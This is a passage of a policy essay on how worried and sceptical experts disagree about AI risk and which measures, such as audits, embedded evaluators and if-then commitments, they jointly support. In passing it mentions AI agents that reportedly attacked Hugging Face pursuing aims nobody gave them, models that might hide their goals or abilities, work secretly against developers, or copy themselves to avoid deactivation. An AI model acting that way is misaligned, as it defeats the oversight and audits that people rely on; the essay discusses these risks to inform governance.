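Labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist" can merge the two questions. A doomer supposedly expects a catastrophe and wants to stop AI, while an accelerationist supposedly expects great benefits and wants to speed it up. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) contrasted the people the investor Marc Andreessen calls doomers with his own "effective accelerationism", a movement in favour of rapid technological progress. Sam Altman, who also appears in the article, fits neither label. He thought AI would probably be great, but had signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

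A legislative committee that invited one witness from each camp would miss people like Amodei. It would also miss Narayanan and Kapoor, who think extinction forecasts are too unreliable to guide policy but support mandatory transparency.

Survey questions can also push people into camps. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents to place themselves on a scale between developing AI quickly and developing it safely. The largest group, 38 per cent, chose "balanced", while 27 per cent leaned towards speed, 2 per cent strongly favoured speed, 20 per cent leaned towards safety and 12 per cent strongly favoured safety.

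Respondents also chose what sort of AI system they would prioritise, with a system's independence and its range of abilities treated as separate matters. Twenty-eight per cent chose highly independent systems with a narrow purpose, 28 per cent chose general-purpose systems with little independence, and only 10 per cent chose systems that were both general and highly independent. The scale from speed to safety can't record the view of someone who wants independent but narrow systems, because that person is bold in one respect and cautious in another.

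### What national security practitioners believe

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey is useful because 87 per cent of the 111 people who completed it were serving or had served in the US government. The median length of service was ten years, and respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and former White House staff.

The respondents' median date for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains was 2032. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. About a quarter saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050.

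Respondents' estimates of the danger didn't determine whether they favoured safety or speed. In the survey, 87 per cent put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 10 per cent or higher, but only 32 per cent favoured safety over speed. If nearly the same people answered both questions, at least 55 per cent of them saw a risk that high and still didn't favour safety, including at least 16 per cent who favoured speed.

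These officials are probably more interested in AI risk than most. The institute recruited them through professional networks and asked them to suggest others, and the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a six-month pause, supported the project. The respondents answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026, before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so some may have changed their minds since.

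### Waiting for scientists to agree

Some people, such as the legal scholar John McGinnis, oppose rules because scientists don't agree about the risk. Others, such as the signatories of the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, want its development prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Both sides ask for scientific agreement, but they disagree about whether development should continue in the meantime. The science can't settle that, because it depends on whether wrongly halting development would be worse than wrongly allowing it.

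Agreement on the size of the risk wouldn't settle the policy, because people differ on how much risk is acceptable. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Of the respondents, 35 per cent set the limit below 1 per cent, 26 per cent set it at 5 per cent or more, and 24 per cent were too uncertain to give one.

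Even if they all agreed that the chance of catastrophe was 3 per cent, they would still disagree about what to do. The 35 per cent with the lowest limits on acceptable risk would find this unacceptable, and the 26 per cent with the highest would accept it. Most of the others would have a limit between 1 and 5 per cent, or none.

The survey report's foreword describes how the physicist Arthur Compton had to estimate, in 1942, the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and then decide whether to go ahead. Physics could help him estimate the chance, but not decide how small it had to be.

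Presenting a policy as the direct result of scientific findings may also damage trust in the findings. Physics Today's *Journalists examine the solution aversion response to climate science* quotes a columnist who complained in 2014 that people on the environmental left had deepened the public divide over climate change by mixing the science with the policies they preferred. People who are told that a policy follows from the science have a reason to attack the science if they oppose the policy.

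Officials who wait for agreement also assume that they will see a warning in time and know how to respond. Thirty-nine per cent of respondents were confident that reliable warning signs would come before human-level AI, and the same share were sceptical. Several respondents wrote that the government had no process for turning a warning into a decision.

Legislators can act on some things without first agreeing on the size of the risk. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senators could support that whatever they thought about the risk of extinction. In the survey, 96 per cent of respondents agreed that only people should decide to use nuclear weapons, although they disagreed widely about the chance of catastrophe. NTIA's 2024 plan for open-weight models also didn't depend on first settling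 how large the danger was.

### How a number loses its meaning

Narayanan and Kapoor describe how an official's estimate can mean something very different to experts. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a p(doom) of 15 per cent, which by their account she considered optimistic. They would call someone a techno-optimist only if the figure were about a thousand times lower, roughly 0.015 per cent.

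In the break-even example, a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe makes the pause worth a net 400 units, while a 0.015 per cent chance doesn't justify even the reporting rule. An official who heard only that Khan was optimistic could therefore use that description to support opposite policies.

Narayanan and Kapoor think few people are trained to use very small or very large numbers in decisions, so most people sort such numbers into rough categories such as "too small to matter". They think experts' precise-looking numbers start as vague fears and become vague fears again when policymakers interpret them.

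Policymakers can also see a forecast without the definition behind it. In 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast on that definition, but they thought the definition was too weak to be much use for policy. An official who saw only the headline could think forecasters were almost certain that machines would match people at everything.

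Even specialists make these mistakes. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) collects remarks from the launch of the institute's survey. Two of those remarks differ from the published results, and the report's description of acceptable risk differs from its data. TVW's interview with Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute contains a similar misstatement of the result of AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers.

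| What the survey found | How someone described it |
|---|---|
| The median estimate was a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years | Mauro quotes Tkeshelashvili: respondents are "very confident" that this will happen |
| 33% said AI already meaningfully raises the risk of biological weapons, and 37% said it would within two to three years | Mauro quotes an adviser at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security: 70% said it already does, and 33% said it will within two to three years |
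| 45% of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe above their own limit, and 16% put it in the same range as their limit | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, in a chart heading: most experts put the risk above their limit |
| The median estimate was a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power | TVW quotes Scher: a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it" |

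The adviser concluded that national security experts agree about the biological risk more than biologists do. She may be right, but her two percentages add up to 103, only 25 people answered that section of the survey, and only a third of them said the risk had already risen.

The figures on acceptable risk come from 56 people. About 34 of them, less than a third of everyone who took the survey, put the risk at or above their own limit. The rest of those who took the survey either put the risk below their limit or didn't give a definite answer to both questions.

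Each retelling made the danger sound greater or more certain than the survey had found. People who think the risk is small could make the opposite mistake, for example by describing a 1 per cent chance of extinction as no chance.

### Doubting a problem because of the remedy

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested whether people doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed remedy. Their experiments dealt with climate change, air pollution and crime. In the climate experiment, described in Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014), Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees during the 21st century. Some also read about a policy that used a carbon tax or another form of regulation, while others read about one that relied on the free market, for example through new green technology.

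Among Republicans, 22 per cent of those who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement claimed, compared with 55 per cent of those who read about the free market. The policy that Democrats read about made no difference to their answers.

Liberals did something similar when they disliked the remedy. In the experiment on crime, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the number of violent break-ins if the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

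Each experiment had only 120 to 188 participants. If half the participants in the climate experiment were Republicans, and half of those read about each policy, each percentage would come from 30 to 47 people. The gap of 33 percentage points would then have a margin of error of 18 to 23 points. So the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be much smaller or larger. Campbell and Kay said larger samples would give a clearer picture.

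If the same thing happens with AI, people will doubt a warning more when it comes with a proposal they dislike, such as a pause, than when it comes with one they like. Jensen Huang dismissed both the danger and the need for new laws, which would fit this pattern, but he may have studied the evidence and not been worried. A researcher could tell which explanation is right only by changing the proposed remedy and asking again about the danger, as Campbell and Kay did.

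The opposite bias is possible too. A company that expects new rules to burden its rivals has an incentive to believe in the danger those rules address.

Outside an experiment, offering people a remedy they like may not be enough to change their minds. Physics Today reports that the journalist Chris Mooney warned against assuming that praising clean energy as a free-market solution would make the climate debate less polarised.

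### Where the comparison with climate fails

The Republicans in the climate experiment doubted a claim with strong scientific support. But a person who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1 per cent disagrees with some experts and agrees with others, so it would be wrong to call the estimate denial or to assume that dislike of regulation explains it.

Campbell said that logically a proposed remedy should not affect belief in the problem. This is less simple for AI, because a p(doom) usually includes a guess about what governments will do. A forecaster who comes to expect a good safeguard therefore has a sound reason to lower their estimate. Disliking the safeguard still does not justify lowering the estimate.

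Climate researchers face the same difficulty but can deal with it more easily because they have a clearer baseline than AI researchers do. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that climate researchers can separate business as usual from efforts to reduce emissions fairly cleanly. They can then estimate how much the planet would warm without those efforts.

AI policy also divides the American parties less clearly than climate policy did in the experiment, since the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill both have sponsors from each party. Solution aversion among officials may therefore depend more on their views of big companies, China or state power than on their party.

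### When the shortcut is reasonable

An official is right to ask how large the risk is before supporting an expensive measure, because the probability at which the measure becomes worth its cost may lie between the estimates of worried and sceptical experts.

Officials also have little time and often depend on others for technical advice. In the national security survey, 59 per cent of respondents said speed of response was among the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats. Several wrote that senior officials lacked technical expertise and relied on companies whose claims they couldn't check. Understandably, an official with an hour for a briefing wants to know which side a witness is on.

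An expert's choice of remedy is also some evidence of how worried they are. Suppose half of all experts are very worried about a catastrophe, and that half of the worried experts and a fifth of the others support a pause. An official who learns that an expert supports a pause should raise the chance that the expert is very worried from 50 to about 71 per cent. If the expert opposes a pause, the chance is still about 38 per cent. Inferring worry from the choice of remedy is better than nothing, but the official would often be wrong, and could ask the expert instead.

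### Questions that keep the two apart

An official could ask an expert these questions in this order. The question about the forecast comes first because participants in Campbell and Kay's research changed their view of a problem after reading about a remedy.

1. **What harm does your estimate cover, by what date, and what does it assume governments will do?** Without this, nobody can compare Khan's 15 per cent with anyone else's figure.
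2. **How did you reach the estimate, and what evidence would change it?** Narayanan and Kapoor want every forecast to come with an explanation of the process and evidence behind it. They also cite a paper by Friedman and Zeckhauser, who argue that two forecasts with the same probability can have very different implications for policy. An estimate that would move a great deal after one year of testing is a reason to pay for the tests.
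3. **How much of the risk would this measure remove, and how could it make things worse?** The expert should answer for each measure separately. China's response matters a great deal for a pause and very little for a rule about reporting accidents.
4. **Would you still support the measure if the risk were ten times smaller, or still oppose it if the risk were ten times greater?** If the answer is yes, the expert's position doesn't depend on the exact forecast, and the official can concentrate on the measure's effects and costs.
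5. **Who would pay for the measure, and would you or your employer gain from it?** Amodei and Huang both have commercial interests in their answers, although they want different things.
6. **How much risk would you accept for the benefits of AI?** Expertise in computer science gives nobody special authority here. The practitioners' own limits ranged from below 1 per cent to more than 20 per cent, and an elected official has to choose a limit on behalf of people who never took part in the survey.

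## Measures that both worried and sceptical scientists support

Worried and sceptical experts support some of the same measures. The best evidence is the joint essay that members of the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* groups published in Asterisk in November 2025, because they had publicly defended opposite forecasts since the spring.

### How the joint essay came about

Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of machine-learning systems, brought the two groups together. He had attended the July 2025 workshop with Thomas Larsen and Sayash Kapoor at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. He wrote a first draft from his conversations with members of both groups, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

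People negotiating a text like this can weaken a sentence until everyone accepts it. The authors believe it is "possible" that AI will outscore the best people on the standard benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. People who put the chance at 30 per cent and at 90 per cent could both sign that. The agreement on measures is firmer, because the authors state what companies and governments should do.

### The shared forecasts

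The authors agree that AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When AI takes over a task, the people who did it will probably be able to switch to another. Research will speed up only moderately, because the parts AI can't do will hold it back.

They also agree that if strong AGI arrived within ten years, its effects wouldn't be normal at all. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor can accept this because they don't expect strong AGI that soon. They think developers can't produce it in a laboratory by making language models larger, and that building it would require a long process of learning from the real world, which would limit the pace of development.

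None of the authors would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They expect the world in early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to make scientific discoveries independently. They all think AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

Most of these forecasts come due between 2027 and 2029, but events in 2026 have tested some of them. The authors had said that AI might soon master even ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model had scored 62.7 per cent under standard conditions and 99.9 per cent with software features that OpenAI had designed for it.

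Narayanan and Kapoor think such scores are weak evidence of whether AI can do the underlying job. An OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, gave their view some support in February 2026. According to The Decoder, at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems OpenAI examined had faulty checks that rejected correct answers, and leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Scores on the test may therefore be too low because of the faulty checks or too high because models had already seen the problems.

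The forecast of moderate acceleration looks weaker if Amodei is right that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. None of the authors thought strong AGI had arrived by then, and they did not expect such a speed-up before it did. But Amodei gave an executive's impression of the whole industry, and the authors had not defined how fast "dramatically" would be.

They also expected AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July pursued aims that nobody had given them.

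The authors still disagree about when strong AGI will exist, how large the gap is between test scores and useful work, and whether automated AI research would cause an explosion of new abilities.

### What the authors would have governments and companies do

The authors agreed on these measures:

- Fund research on alignment, including ways to read a model's written reasoning, inspect its internal workings and supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Treat every AI system as possibly misaligned in the meantime.
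- Keep current AI from controlling critical systems autonomously, including data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions.
- Require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures, and have independent auditors test systems during training and at the end of it. Protect whistleblowers, and give independent researchers legal protection to study models.
- Build technical expertise inside governments, so that officials can evaluate models and organise defences that AI companies can't provide.
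- Watch for rapid self-improvement taking place in secret. Companies should quickly publish information about capability trends, safety incidents and the rules they try to instil in their models.
- Help useful AI products spread through the economy, partly because defenders learn from using them.

The essay reaches agreement by leaving out a pause, licences and restrictions on open weights, the remedies that divide experts most.

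The two sides also disagree about how important some of their points of agreement are. Narayanan and Kapoor consider alignment helpful but expect other controls to provide much of the protection. Kokotajlo's group thinks those controls will fail as AI becomes superhuman, making it essential to solve alignment.

### Other signs of agreement

In 2024 Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a policy analyst who is generally sceptical of AI regulation, jointly proposed transparency rules for frontier developers, including protection for whistleblowers. Their agreement shows that a compromise is possible, but not how many others would accept it.

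RAND, an American research organisation, has looked more for shared goals than for shared rules. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that people can benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives while living alongside it, and if rival powers remain stable enough for anyone to arrange this. Yuan (2026), who introduced a Chinese version at Fudan University, highlighted the claim that the United States and China both want to avoid futures in which they can no longer determine their own course. Almost anyone could accept these goals, but they would give an official little help in choosing between a reporting rule and a pause.

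*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), proposes making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter other countries' AI-enabled weapons, because both would be useful however quickly AI advances. It recommends neither trying to win the race to advanced AI nor slowing it.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expect by 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that more than 80 per cent expect the governance of AI to be fragmented, and only 5 per cent expect domestic regulators and courts to keep up. Forty-six per cent expect that a few actors will be able to build frontier AI, while 54 per cent expect that dozens of states and other groups will. The survey is weak evidence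 of agreement on measures because it asked what would happen, not what governments should do, and people who expect regulators to fall behind can still disagree about whether to give them more power.

In September 2026, companies whose leaders disagree about the danger of AI signed a White House accord on independent evaluations. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the signatories included Nvidia and Meta as well as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. That month, Nvidia's Jensen Huang dismissed doomsday scenarios and said new laws were unnecessary. He could support the accord without changing his mind on either point because it is voluntary.

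### Why the 2023 survey of experts cannot settle the matter

A survey from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, appears to show the widest agreement. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do, and 51 replied. On average, 85.2 per cent of respondents agreed with each statement, and 98 per cent supported independent audits of models before release.

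If 50 of the 51 respondents supported audits, 54 per cent of those invited would be in favour even if all 41 people who didn't reply opposed them, so the low number of replies is not the main problem.

The larger problem is that the researchers looked for people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and they acknowledge that their list probably favoured experts they already knew. People who think advanced AI poses little danger rarely build a career in making it safe. The summary by Schuett and colleagues names the 33 respondents who agreed to be identified. Eleven of them worked at Google DeepMind and three worked for or advised Open Philanthropy, which paid for the adversarial collaboration. Narayanan, Kapoor and Yann LeCun are not among the 33, although 18 other respondents stayed anonymous.

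Schuett and colleagues also didn't ask how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was, so nobody can compare the worried with the sceptical even within the sample. Field also worried that people interested in AI safety were more likely to answer, but at least separated academics, industry researchers and safety researchers. A better study would ask the same people to respond to both the 50 statements about companies and Field's nine about risk.

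The survey also used broad statements, such as that companies should set "appropriate safety restrictions", and respondents took a median of 11 minutes to complete it. Schuett and colleagues suspect that more precise statements would have got less support.

Even these experts agreed less with statements that were closer to the disputed remedies. Registering large training runs with a government scored 1.1 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.8 for audits. About 14 per cent disagreed that companies should keep powerful models closed unless they can show that release is safe, one of the highest rates of disagreement in the survey. Notifying a government before release scored an average of 0.5 among company employees and 1.5 among academics, but those groups had only 25 and 13 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

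*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed specialists in several kinds of risk, but not experts in labour markets, education or the creative industries. The results exclude another 29 people who started the survey but didn't finish it.

A more reliable method would include opponents. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that there is no established process for reaching scientific agreement on AI policy. He wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to start one modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. That panel chooses authors from open nominations and balances them by region and discipline. They reach conclusions by discussion instead of voting, use standard phrases for degrees of likelihood, and record dissent. The process is slow, and the panel publishes a full assessment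 only about every five years.

### Why people who disagree about the risk agree on measures

Even a very small risk can justify a measure that costs little. The hypothetical reporting rule, for example, was worth its cost at a 0.05 per cent chance of catastrophe. Some of these measures also have benefits that don't depend on catastrophe. According to the joint essay, openness about AI development would help even if AI never learned to improve itself.

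Information is also valuable to both sides, although not equally. Suppose a pause has a net benefit of 250 units if AI is dangerous and a net loss of 50 if it is safe. A worried expert puts the chance that AI is dangerous at 50 per cent, and a sceptic puts it at 2 per cent. An audit can reveal the danger and never raises a false alarm.

| | Worried expert | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI is dangerous | 50% | 2% |
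| Best choice without an audit | Pause, worth 100 units on average | No pause, worth 0 |
| Gain from an audit that always detects danger | 25 | 5 |
| Gain from an audit that detects danger half the time | 0 | 2.5 |

If a perfect audit costs one unit, both experts should want it, because it might show the worried expert that a pause is unnecessary or the sceptic that one is needed.

An audit that detects danger only half the time is useful to the sceptic but not to the worried expert, who would still see a one in three chance that AI is dangerous after a clean result and would pause anyway. A clean result would change that decision only if the audit detected more than 80 per cent of dangers. The worried expert therefore has reason to insist on a more thorough audit than the sceptic needs.

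### Agreeing on an act without agreeing on the reason

People can agree on what to do without agreeing on why. In a 1995 article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement. Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap*, hoping that researchers who study present harms, such as biased algorithms, could cooperate with researchers who worry about much more advanced AI. They recommend such agreements when a problem is urgent and people are unlikely to resolve the underlying dispute soon. They write that agreements of this kind made the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

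Stix and Maas give the example of scientists who opposed defences against ballistic missiles in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists kept to a few concrete policy goals and built links with officials and Soviet colleagues, which helped to bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Stix and Maas contrast this with nanotechnology, where a public quarrel between two leading figures in 2003 turned the field into a caricature. These cases suggest that unity helps, but they also differed in other ways, notably in that two superpowers had an interest in limiting an arms race.

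Auditing is an example from the joint essay. Kokotajlo's group fears that a company will automate its own research in secret and that a model will hide its real goals. An auditor who sees the model during training could raise the alarm before the company relies on it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect harm to come mainly from the use of AI and don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. They can still want audits because customers, regulators and researchers would learn whether a company's safety claims were true. Audits would also help Narayanan and Kapoor find out if they were wrong about self-improvement.

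Stix and Maas warn that such agreements can break down when circumstances change, because nobody has specified their limits. The rule against AI controlling critical systems could break down this way. In a footnote to the joint essay, Kokotajlo's group says it may one day make sense to hand important decisions to AI, once researchers have rigorously shown that it is aligned or under adequate control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep doing the work of controlling AI. Both sides support the rule for today's systems but may disagree about it once better ones arrive.

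Stix and Maas worry that an early agreement can end a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. They also worry that people will settle on a principle too vague to require anything in particular. The terms that companies and evaluators have worked out since September 2026 show how much arrangements called "audits" can differ.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Dario Amodei's proposal for such evaluators included offices, access badges and company laptops. Sam Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. The Indian Express quotes Amodei's argument that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. Elon Musk replied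 that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this reply endorsed the argument without committing Musk to any policy.

Anthropic has since divided outside evaluators into three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. In October, METR became the only evaluator at the highest level, with six researchers inside the company.

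OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. One of the partners, Apollo Research, studies whether AI models deceive people and will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
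|---|---|---|
| Access | Tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors; Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and some researchers |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
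| What the company can ask to remove from reports | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI's other agreements are also limited. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, although it had asked to examine internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. According to thezvi, none of the four will do the main job Amodei described, which is to check whether the company follows its own safety practices. Three former OpenAI safety researchers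 have said that the terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants to.

OpenAI describes these as first assessments and plans a broader one with Transluce in early 2027, so the terms may improve.

### Where agreement on auditing stops

The joint essay supports audits of frontier developers but doesn't define which companies count as one. Setting a threshold would reopen the dispute between Amodei and David Sacks about how many smaller firms the rules would burden. The two groups might also want auditors to examine different things. Kokotajlo's group would care most about training and a company's use of its own models, while Narayanan and Kapoor would have more reason to examine products in use.

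Worried and sceptical scientists would also have to agree on who can be an auditor. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. This matters to sceptics as well as worried scientists, because an auditor who depends on a company could hide faulty products as easily as dangerous ones. Sceptics would also want protection against auditors who favour stricter regulation, since they could have the opposite bias.

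The small number of reviewers is another limit. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He notes that large banks, which Anthropic uses as its comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. Krell's company sells security services, but the numbers support him, since six people must read internal records produced by thousands.

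The joint essay doesn't cover what should happen after a failed audit. The embedded evaluators can publish their findings, but the reported terms give them no power to stop a model. Kokotajlo's group, which wants governments to pause development, would presumably want a failed audit to stop the model. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions based on estimates that the public can't examine. A failed audit could meet their standard, but only if the auditor can publish the evidence. OpenAI's right to ask for the removal of evidence could therefore determine whether a finding can justify a restriction that sceptics would accept.

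### Whether such measures are too weak

Some people who think the risk is very high regard most of these measures as a distraction. In June 2026 Anthropic released a legislative proposal on testing frontier models, alongside an essay by Amodei on AI policy. Amadori, of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, replied that the proposal did not address catastrophic risks. He argued that people will survive superintelligence only if governments restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, and that rules about releasing it are not enough.

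If Amadori is right about the danger, a company could pass every audit and still build something that nobody can control. Audits could make matters worse if officials took a clean result as proof of safety. In the invented example, an audit that misses half of all dangers gives the worried expert no reason to change course, but a legislator could use it as an excuse to do nothing.

Supporters of audits reply that stronger measures need evidence that most people don't yet have. Lawfare quotes Amodei as saying that the search for evidence of danger must be honest enough that it "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger". Sceptics have a reason to cooperate with such a search. Without that search, advocates of a worldwide restriction must persuade governments with forecasts that many scientists reject.

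This reply is convincing only if evidence leads to action in time. More than 70 per cent of the foreign policy experts Brandt and Segal surveyed said a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change, so they seem to doubt that reports alone will be enough. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, which leaves about two years to collect evidence and act on it. Supporters of audits can answer that governments can prepare for a pause at the same time, as Jeremie and Edouard Harris recommend.

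### If-then commitments

Governments and companies could respond faster by deciding in advance what they will do. In an if-then commitment, they agree to take a specific step if a test or event shows a specific danger. People who disagree about how likely the danger is can accept the same commitment, because those who think it unlikely expect never to need the step.

Suppose the experts in the earlier example consider committing to a pause, which would cost 50 units, if an audit shows that AI is dangerous. The sceptic thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of that result, so the commitment has an expected cost of one unit. The worried expert thinks the chance is 50 per cent, which makes the expected cost 25 units, but considers the pause well worth it if the audit does show danger.

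Worried and sceptical scientists would still have to agree on the condition that triggers a measure. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought evaluators were very unlikely to find a leading model that could copy itself and avoid deactivation, so agreeing to act on such a finding seemed to commit them to little. But the finding would have raised their estimate of the danger only to 1 per cent, too low to justify the hypothetical pause, so they would have had no reason to promise one on that condition. They might have accepted a less demanding step, such as tighter security, or a pause tied to stronger evidence, though stronger evidence would probably arrive later.

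The condition also has to be something inspectors can observe. Amodei says Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could build it safely, but outsiders can't tell when a company has changed its mind. Kokotajlo fears that a model might conceal its abilities, which could also keep a condition from ever being met.

The idea had support early on. Respondents to the 2023 survey on average rated the statement that companies should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" at 1.6. Company employees rated it 1.4 and everyone else 1.9, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The statement didn't specify which capabilities would be dangerous enough or who would decide, and Schuett and colleagues called for more work on what companies should do when they find dangerous capabilities.

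Companies have since written conditions into their safety policies, with a mixed record. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened security and added protections against weapons misuse for its Claude Opus 4 model, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a threshold in its policy. Such safeguards cost a company much less than stopping. A month earlier, OpenAI had revised its framework to say it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under that clause, the least careful company could lead the others to loosen their commitments.

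Companies can also easily narrow voluntary promises later. OpenAI's November agreements offered less access than Altman had promised in September, and no outsider could hold the company to the original terms. Karpf, who questions whether the industry should police itself at all, would expect this from companies competing for customers and investors.

A law could fix the conditions for suspending a model so that companies couldn't rewrite them under pressure. The FRONTIER Act would partly do this by letting the government suspend a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but officials would judge each case as it arose. Basing the conditions on published tests would give sceptics more reason to trust them and worried experts more reason to believe that someone would act when a model failed.
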